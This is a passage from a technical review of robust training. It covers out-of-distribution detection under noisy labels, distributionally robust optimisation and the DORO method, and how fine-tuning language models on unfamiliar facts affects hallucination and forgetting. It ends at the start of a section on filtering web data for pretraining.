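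| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| RRL | 74.6% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| L2B | 58.4% | 0.68 | 0.60 |

ProMix was the most accurate method but ranked fourth at recognising far-OOD images. The mismatch between accuracy and recognition was greater on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, where UNICON and RRL had almost the same accuracy (93.7% and 93.9%) but far-OOD AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.51.

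Mao and colleagues attribute the problem to "uncertainty collapse", in which images that the network misclassifies with low confidence get the same scores as unfamiliar ones. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones fell from about 0.71 after training on clean labels to about 0.50 after training on noisy ones. They also divided the test images by correctness and confidence to locate the overlap. But in their breakdown for CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, the network classified only about 32% of the images correctly, far fewer than any network in the table, so the breakdown may be weak evidence about the more accurate methods.

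On naturally noisy data, the most accurate method did not always have the highest AUROC. On Food101N, RRL had the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC. On Animal-10N, a set of animal pictures with human labelling errors, ProMix was the most accurate at 84.1%, with an AUROC of 0.83. UNICON had a higher AUROC of 0.87 but an accuracy of only 71.7%. Most of the results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

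The study shows that accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a model recognizes unfamiliar images, although accuracy and AUROC tended to rise together across all its tests, with a correlation of about 0.71. It doesn't show that the methods worsen this recognition compared with ordinary training on the same noisy labels, because it doesn't report AUROCs for ordinary training. Wei and colleagues did include ordinary training, using the highest class probability as the score and ten sets of unfamiliar images. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its AUROC was only 0.55. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.94 and ODNL raised it to 0.97, so a method can improve both accuracy and the recognition of unfamiliar images.

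Mao and colleagues also reduced the problem without using real OOD images. They generated artificial outliers near the boundaries between classes in the network's feature space, and trained the network to give them a different energy from trusted images. Adding this to PSSCL on CIFAR-10 raised far-OOD AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06 across four kinds of artificial label noise, and accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Detection improved less consistently for near-OOD images, the kind a web search is most likely to return.

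## Outliers and rare groups in worst-case training

Small-loss selection drops the samples with high losses, which can remove rare classes along with the noise. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead concentrates training on those samples, because they may come from small groups for which the model works badly. If they are outliers, DRO gives them the most influence on the model.

### Training on the worst-off samples

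Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can score well while failing a group that makes up 1% of the data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that this method needs group labels for all training and validation samples, and that these labels often don't exist.

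Without group labels, DRO minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions $Q$ that are close enough to the training distribution $P$:

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Here $D$ measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$, and $\rho$ is the largest difference allowed. For one choice of $D$, the worst $Q$ contains only the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses. The average loss of that fraction is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, so a low CVaR guarantees a low average loss for every group. Another version, χ²-DRO, replaces the sharp cutoff with weights proportional to how far each sample's loss exceeds a threshold.

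Suppose ten samples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 9.0. The mean is 1.40. With $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR is the average of the worst two, or 5.25. Ordinary training gives each sample a tenth of the total weight, while CVaR training gives half each to the samples with losses of 1.5 and 9.0 and none to the other eight.

If the loss of 9.0 comes from a wrong label, half of each training step goes towards fitting an error. Dropping that sample lowers the objective, the average of the worst two losses, from 5.25 to 1.35, and training then concentrates on two samples that are merely difficult. The objective falls by the same amount if the dropped sample was the only one from a rare group, but in that case the method has excluded the group it was meant to protect.

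Outliers do more damage when $\alpha$ is small. If 1% of the samples are outliers and have the highest losses, they make up a tenth of the worst 10% of the data but half of the worst 2%. DRO is therefore most vulnerable to outliers when it is used to protect very small groups.

### Signs of the problem in real data

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with both kinds of DRO on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. The training set had 5,049 records, and the groups were white people, people of other races, men and women. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group. Its accuracy also fluctuated during training, even though its training loss fell steadily.

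They then trained a model in the ordinary way, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining records, DRO was accurate and stable. This is weak evidence about outliers. The models misclassify about 30% of people in the test data, so many of the removed records were probably correct but described people whose behaviour was hard to predict. In a second, more convincing test, Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both kinds of DRO became much less accurate and stable.

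*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) found a similar effect in linear regression. Its version of DRO gives more weight to batches with high losses, though it doesn't optimise for the worst case directly. It did better than ordinary least squares on clean data but worse when outliers replaced 5% of the observations. Filtering out the worst-fitting observations at each step made it better than least squares again.

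### How DORO works

The filter that Bariletto and colleagues used comes from DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), the method that Zhai and colleagues proposed. DORO ignores a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Formally, it minimises

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(f) = \min_{P'} \left\{\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f;P') \,:\, P_{train} = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon\tilde P\right\}$$

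where $P'$ is any distribution that could be left after removing a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training distribution, and $\tilde P$ is the part removed. For a given model $f$, removing the samples with the highest losses gives the minimum. In practice, DORO works on one batch at a time:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ samples and compute their losses.
2. Set aside the $\epsilon n$ samples with the highest losses, rounded down.
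3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that minimises $\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{mean}\left[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\right]$ over the remaining samples. The minimum is their CVaR.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce this value, with $\eta$ held fixed.

For the ten losses above, with nothing set aside, $\eta=1.5$ gives 1.5 + 0.75/0.2 = 5.25, the same as averaging the worst two.

In one DORO experiment, a batch had 400 images, $\epsilon$ was 0.005 and $\alpha$ was 0.2. DORO therefore ignored the two images with the highest losses and trained on roughly the 80 highest-loss images among the other 398. The ignored images stay in the dataset, so they can influence later steps if their losses fall relative to the others.

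### Accuracy and stability

Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. Each has 16 overlapping groups, such as blond men or toxic comments that mention Muslims. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

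| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

The clearest benefit is on CelebA, where CVaR with DORO was 18 points more accurate than ordinary training on the worst group and only 2 points less accurate on average. DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the matching DRO method in all six comparisons, but in three of them the 95% confidence intervals overlap. DORO also had an extra setting to tune, and Zhai and colleagues tuned the settings for worst-group accuracy. Adding DORO to χ²-DRO on CelebA lowered average accuracy by almost 2 points, although they say that DORO consistently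 improves average accuracy too.

DORO also made training more stable. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0 for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ²-DRO. Ordinary training was still the most stable, at 0.7.

These results depend on group labels in the validation set, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the best model from each training run. When they instead chose the model with the highest average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 45.8% for ordinary training, 45.4% for CVaR with DORO, 39.3% for CVaR alone, and about 21% or 22% for both χ² methods. Ordinary training also came first under two other selection rules that ignore groups. DORO can train without group labels, but there is no evidence here that it helps when the validation set has no group labels either.

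### Choosing how much to discard

In theory, $\epsilon$ should be at least as large as the true contamination rate, which is usually unknown. Zhai and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by trying several values. On CelebA with $\alpha=0.2$, worst-group accuracy rose with $\epsilon$ up to 0.005 and then fell. The best value was 0.01 for CivilComments and 0.2 for COMPAS.

They conjecture that the peak on CelebA is close to the dataset's real noise level. But it could also be where DORO starts to discard too many images from rare groups. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, or 0.85% of the training set. A batch of 400 contains 3.4 of them on average, and DORO discards two images per batch at $\epsilon=0.005$ and four at $\epsilon=0.01$. The improvement in worst-group accuracy suggests that DORO didn't discard all the blond men, but the paper doesn't report which images DORO discarded.

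The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was 0.2 or more for the DORO methods, far above the smallest group's 0.85% share. Outliers could explain this. If 0.5% of the images were outliers with the highest losses, they would make up well over half of the worst 0.85% but only 2.5% of the worst 20%. But with an $\alpha$ this large, a low CVaR no longer guarantees a low loss for the smallest group.

Zhai and colleagues do prove a guarantee for contaminated data. If $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma$ is a limit on the root-mean-square loss over the clean data, the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of

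$$3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

For CelebA with $\epsilon=0.005$, the second quantity is about 25$\sigma$. The average loss of a group with 0.85% of the data already can't exceed about 11$\sigma$, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful there.

### Why the losses can't settle the question

Another of their proofs shows that the conflict between removing outliers and protecting rare groups isn't specific to DORO. It uses two models and a small set of samples that may or may not be outliers. Here is a version with numbers:

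| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 99% of the samples | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss on the other 1% | 10 | 0.5 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth, if the 1% are genuine | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth, if the 1% are outliers | 0 | 0.5 |

Model B is better if the 1% are a genuine minority, and Model A is better if they are outliers. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these data can select the better model in both. DORO with $\epsilon=0.01$ always selects Model A, and CVaR without DORO always selects Model B.

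Choosing correctly requires information beyond the losses. With group labels, for example, one could limit the share of each group that a filter discards, so that no group disappears. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending DORO's approach to group DRO but leave this to future work. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) instead uses a feature of the data, reducing the influence of people with extreme capital gains. It reports higher accuracy in every racial group than the other methods tested. This approach is appropriate only if such people really are outliers, since some people do have very large capital gains.

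### The case against DORO's algorithm

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that DORO's theory doesn't match its algorithm. The theory describes the model with the lowest possible DORO risk, but nobody has proved that training one batch at a time finds that model, or shown how long it would take.

They also show that the algorithm can fail at estimating a mean. In their example, the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a data point, and $\alpha=1$, so DORO averages the points it keeps. The clean points follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. The outliers all lie at distance $\sqrt d$ from zero in the same direction.

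With 10,000 dimensions and 10% outliers, nearly every clean point is about 100 from zero, as the outliers are, so distance from zero doesn't separate them. Averaging all the data gives an estimate 10 units from zero, in the direction of the outliers. The squared distance from this estimate is 90² = 8,100 to an outlier and about 10,100 to a typical clean point. With $\epsilon=0.1$, DORO therefore discards a tenth of the data, all of it clean. This raises the outliers' share from 10% to 11.1% and makes the estimate worse, moving it to about 11.1. Li and colleagues warn that repeated steps may pull the estimate further towards the outliers. In this example it would stay near 11.1, because each batch loses the same share of clean points.

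This special case shows that a high loss is an unreliable sign of an outlier once the outliers have influenced the model. It has no worst-case component, though, and it doesn't contradict DORO's better results on CelebA.

Their remaining objection is that DORO's error bound shrinks too slowly as contamination falls. DORO's theory assumes limits on the moments of the loss, such as its mean square, and for mean estimation it bounds the distance from the true mean by a multiple of $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Methods from robust statistics achieve $\epsilon^{3/4}$ under a comparable assumption about the data. At 1% contamination, these are 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constants. Zhai and colleagues prove that DORO's rate is the best possible for losses in general, but specialised methods can use the additional structure of mean estimation to do better.

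### Handling contamination and shift separately

Li and colleagues propose a method that doesn't focus on samples with high losses. They define closeness by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the samples to turn one distribution into another. If only the features can shift, the worst-case loss within a distance $\rho$ has a simple form for many linear models:

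$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] + \rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution, $w$ is the vector of coefficients and $\zeta$ limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output. For logistic regression, $\zeta=1$, so coefficients of (3, 4) and $\rho=0.1$ add a penalty of 0.5. Keeping the coefficients small therefore protects against shift, and outliers can distort only the average loss.

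To limit that distortion, the method replaces an ordinary average in each training step with a robust mean. To compute it, the method finds the direction in which the data vary most, reduces the weight of the points furthest out in that direction, and repeats. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance is about 900 in the direction of the outliers and about 1 in every other direction, so the outliers are easy to find even though their distances from zero are normal.

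Even if an adversary inspects the data and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of them with arbitrary points, the error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ for a given model size and data spread, so four times the contamination doubles the bound. The proof requires a convex loss that depends on a weighted sum of the features and grows no faster than linearly. It also requires clean features with bounded variance in every direction, and a number of samples roughly proportional to $d/\epsilon$. Logistic regression and support vector machines can meet these conditions, but deep networks don't.

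The method prepares a model for small shifts in the features, whereas CVaR prepares it for a population made up mostly of one group. The method gives no special protection to a group that makes up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, and the robust mean may even treat all the group's members as outliers.

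## Fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know

In worst-case training, an outlier is unusual compared with the other samples, but a sample can also be unfamiliar compared with what a particular model has already learned. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and picks up many facts. In fine-tuning, it learns how to respond to requests from a much smaller set of questions and answers. If one of those answers contains a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining, the sample is unfamiliar to that model, though it may be familiar to another.

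The question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County" is correct and is the kind of question people will later ask the model, so it isn't OOD in the sense used so far. Nothing in it would cause a quality filter for pretraining text to remove it. But fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it hallucinate, which means giving plausible but false answers, on other questions it used to answer correctly.

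### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect in PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. They used questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals, from a dataset based on the public database Wikidata. To find out which answers the pretrained model knew, they asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions and answers. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random draws from its other likely answers. The results sort the questions into four grades:

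| Grade | Most probable answer | Random draws | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

The grading seems reliable, because no model fine-tuned on a single grade, or on the natural mix of grades, answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

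They then built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. They trained for 50 epochs, by which time the model had memorised every answer, and also recorded its accuracy with early stopping, which keeps the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and the tenth. The people and places in the test questions don't appear in the training set, so the model can answer only from what it learned in pretraining.

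### Keeping or removing the unknown facts

Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts in the training set rose, however long training lasted. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. But a set of fixed size with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, a problem that He and colleagues pointed out in experiments with unlabelled images. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also deleted the unknown facts and trained on the remaining known ones. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with the unknown facts were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

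The timing matters because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known answers in the training set but few of the unknown ones. Across all the training sets and epochs, a simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy (in per cent)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. If half the facts are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of fact that weren't in the training set, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were.

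Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one grade at a time. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

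Training on the facts the model knew best did not produce the best results. With early stopping, keeping only highly known facts would give accuracy 3 points lower than not filtering. Training on maybe-known facts worked better, mainly because it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%.

These experiments used a single model and short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a later comparison of remedies, cites controlled studies that found the same harm in long answers and in general instruction data.

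### Falling back on a learned guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that also suggests a remedy. If nothing the model has learned connects a training question with its answer, training can still lower the loss by teaching the model which answers such questions tend to have. The best guess that ignores the question is

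$$P_{guess} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \ell(P, y_i)$$

For the usual loss, $-\ln P(y_i)$, this guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar samples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this guess for any unfamiliar question.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B on exam questions with four options. In the first copy's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

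Their second test used trivia questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. A model trained on the correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they changed the labels of the unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. As a control, they trained a third model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but didn't match them to the unfamiliar questions. This model gave that reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the effect depends on which samples carry the label.

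Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-unknown training set. Among the questions that the model did answer, 61.8% of the answers were correct, both with early stopping and after 50 epochs. Converting their results to shares of all test questions shows what this costs:

| Training labels | Stopping point | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
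| Original | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Relabelled | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Relabelled | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed well over half the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones. Only a third of the test questions were unknown, so the model must have replied "I don't know" to some questions whose answers it had learned in pretraining. Whether relabelling is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%. With early stopping, the model trained on the original labels would score −85 per 100 questions on this scale, and the model trained on the new labels would score about +5.

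Long answers are harder to relabel because a single biography can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, and someone would have to write a version that leaves out only the unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The reward model also guesses when a topic is unfamiliar, and if it guesses too high, it rewards false statements. The researchers therefore trained it on answers written by the same pretrained model, whose answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly false and had low scores. The reward model then gave low scores to answers on unfamiliar topics in general.

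With this method, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% for ordinary fine-tuning. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. However, the same automatic fact-checker provided both the training scores and the final results, so some of the gain may come from fitting the fact-checker.

### Forgetting through interference

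A learned guess explains wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, but fine-tuning on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on highly known ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat this as forgetting, in which learning new facts disturbs facts already stored in the model. They fine-tuned the open 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy rose to 93% within two epochs, as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

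To find the cause, they assigned made-up places to real countries. Some of the names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with a million codes it fell by at most 4. A lack of storage space therefore can't explain the forgetting. They also tested names in which codes replaced one or two of the pieces, using 10,000 new facts of each kind:

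| New names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced by codes | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by a code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the names, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues also see the results as evidence against the idea that training on unknown facts of any kind teaches a model to guess. The results are weaker evidence against Kang and colleagues' version of this idea, because a habit of guessing learned from questions about codes might not carry over to questions about Milan.

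Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each place has a vector $k$ and each country a vector $u$. A matrix $W$ links them, so that country $y$ gets the score $u_y^\top W k$ for that place. One training step on a new place $j$ in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

$$\eta\;u_y^\top(u_a-\bar u)\;\,k_j^\top k_h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the similarity of the two places. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Greece's score for Milan rises too, by seven times as much at a similarity of 0.7 as at 0.1. Enough such steps can move Greece above Italy.

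In this account, the risk of forgetting an old fact grows with the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to it. This gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but it fails when the measured similarities are used to compare training sets of different sizes. A million codes with a similarity of 0.45 give a product of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't give more than 10,000, yet the codes caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and the measured similarity is probably too crude to use in the formula.

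### Staying close to an earlier copy of the model

Their remedy, self-distillation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy of the model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions.

In its simplest form, the loss for one word of the answer is

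$$-\ln p_y + \lambda \sum_v t_v \ln\frac{t_v}{p_v}$$

where $p_v$ and $t_v$ are the probabilities that the model and the teacher give to word $v$, and $y$ is the correct word. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest when the correct word has a probability of $(1+t_y)/2$ and every other word has half its teacher probability. Suppose a new place is in Greece, but the teacher gives Italy 0.6 and Greece 0.1. Ordinary training pushes Greece towards 1 and Italy towards 0, whereas self-distillation aims for 0.55 and 0.30. Greece still comes first, so the model has learned the fact with a smaller change to its predictions. The published version adds a temperature setting that alters these numbers, but the correct word still ends up with at least half the probability at the lowest loss.

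The table compares self-distillation with other kinds of training, with results in per cent. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the network and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Attention layers pass information between words.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
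| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Known facts only | | 95.8 |

Kaplan and colleagues report that self-distillation reduces forgetting from 15 points to 2 when measured from the peak during training, and from 18 points to 5 when compared with training on known facts only. The model learns about 1 point less new knowledge as a result. Training only the attention layers protects old facts slightly better, but the model then learns almost no new ones. The benefit of self-distillation was similar in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where accuracy on other known facts was about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% under ordinary training.

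### Ending with a few known facts

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) traced the harm to a change in attention. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. Through further pretraining, they taught the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the details of 2,000 of them, and kept half of those 2,000 for testing. The other 1,000 remained unknown to the model.

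When all the fine-tuning questions about birth years involved unknown people, accuracy on the birth years of known people was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when those questions involved known people. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact, for which the fine-tuning questions still involved known people, fell by at most about 3 points. The model also gave less weight to the person's name when answering. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers steady during training reduced the harm, which suggests the change in attention is part of the cause.

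The harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Training on one kind of reasoning question about unknown people lowered accuracy on that kind of question by about 26%. Accuracy fell by 17% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as "Who died later?" instead of "Who died first?", and by only 7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. This fits the interference account, but the overlap is in the wording of the questions as well as in the names.

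KnownPatch is a remedy that puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. In the experiments, models were trained on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. With 20%, accuracy was close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Training on the same samples in random order gave clearly lower accuracy, and the difference was already large with 5%. Both orders gave every sample the same weight, so sample weights alone don't determine accuracy.

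KnownPatch also helps to show that the first stage of training made facts the model already knew harder to recall, but didn't erase them. The people in the test weren't in the patch, so the model can't have relearned their facts from it. The patch even helped with kinds of fact that it didn't include. Dang and colleagues don't report how many of the new facts the model still knows after the patch, so it's unclear how much new knowledge is lost. The model may not have learned many of the new facts in the first place, since it learned only about half the unknown training facts in three epochs, the usual training length in their experiments.

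### Softening the loss on risky words

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep every sample but change the loss on words that state facts. A preprocessing step marks these words and gives each sentence a risk $r$ between 0 and 1, which is higher if the sentence has less support. If a sentence depends on a riskier one before it, it takes on the higher risk. The added loss for a marked word is

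$$-\lambda\,r\,\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the word in the training answer. The ordinary loss pushes $p$ towards 1. The added loss grows without limit as $p$ gets close to 1, so it discourages near-certainty about risky words.

The penalty applies only if the training word would still be the model's most probable word after its probability $p$ was reduced to $(1-r)p$, where $r$ is the risk. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1. At a risk of 0.3, the word's probability would fall to 0.56 and the runner-up's would rise to 0.22, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, they would be 0.16 and 0.42, so it doesn't. At a risk of 1, the word's probability would fall to zero, so the penalty never applies. The method therefore exempts the words with the least support, although it is meant to discourage confidence in poorly supported facts.

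Xu, Zheng and Song trained three models on about the same kind of data, real chat questions with answers from another language model. They compared PRISM with NOVA, which filters out samples that are unfamiliar to the model, and SEAL, which lets the model abstain from predicting a word. The table gives the average score on three factual tests:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
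| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.01 | 72.98 | 71.47 |
| Filtering (NOVA) | 74.35 | 74.89 | 67.15 |
| Abstention (SEAL) | 72.96 | 75.04 | 71.42 |
| PRISM | 74.49 | 75.73 | 72.91 |

PRISM has the highest score for every model, but the tests are poor measures of forgetting. In two of them, the model answered questions using documents it was given, and the third measured whether its text agreed with a reference document. The gains may also be partly due to chance. On Qwen3 4B, a tiny penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 60.8 to 53.4, while $\lambda=0.1$ raised it to 63.4. This erratic pattern suggests that scores can vary by several points between runs. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many new facts the models learned.

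### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it requires | New facts given up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Grading every sample for each model | All |
| Early stopping | A development set | Most |
| Relabelling as "I don't know" | Grading every sample for each model | All |
| Training attention layers only | No extra data | Almost all |
| Self-distillation | Some known facts and a second copy of the model | About 1 point |
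| KnownPatch | A small set of known facts | Not reported |
| PRISM | Marking facts and rating their risk | Not reported |

Grading how well a model knows each fact takes a lot of computation, and the grades are valid only for that model. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question, more than 15 million in total. *KARL* (2026) makes the same objection to "I don't know" labels, and adds that training on them teaches a model to refuse in fixed patterns instead of deciding flexibly when to answer.

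Filtering can also make a model lose knowledge it already had. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 15% to below 5%, but it stayed at about 14% when the training set included unknown facts. A filter that removes only the unknown facts may avoid this loss, but it still requires grading the facts.

Early stopping takes much less compute, but the best point to stop may differ between abilities. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Its accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% after three epochs. It followed instructions best after four epochs, but by then its accuracy on known facts had fallen to 80.3%, a drop of about 15 correct answers on the 229-question test.

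After five epochs, factual accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary training, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention layers were trained. A language model judge compared answers after four epochs with reference answers, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer in 50.5% of cases with ordinary training, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. These rates vary by 1 or 2 points between runs, so self-distillation probably did not improve the answers, but there is no sign that it made them worse.

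## Filtering web data for pretraining

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, from far more text than anyone could check. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains spam, menus and garbled text as well as articles. Developers usually discard most of the archive before training. Recent experiments suggest this is the right choice for today's models but may not be for much larger ones.

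In pretraining, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the token that follows. If the target distribution is well-written prose, most junk text is a case of covariate shift. A list of product codes, for example, rarely appears in good prose, but it doesn't teach the model a wrong way to continue an ordinary sentence. A page containing the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" is a case of conditional shift, because it teaches the model to continue an ordinary sentence with the wrong token.

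### How a quality filter works

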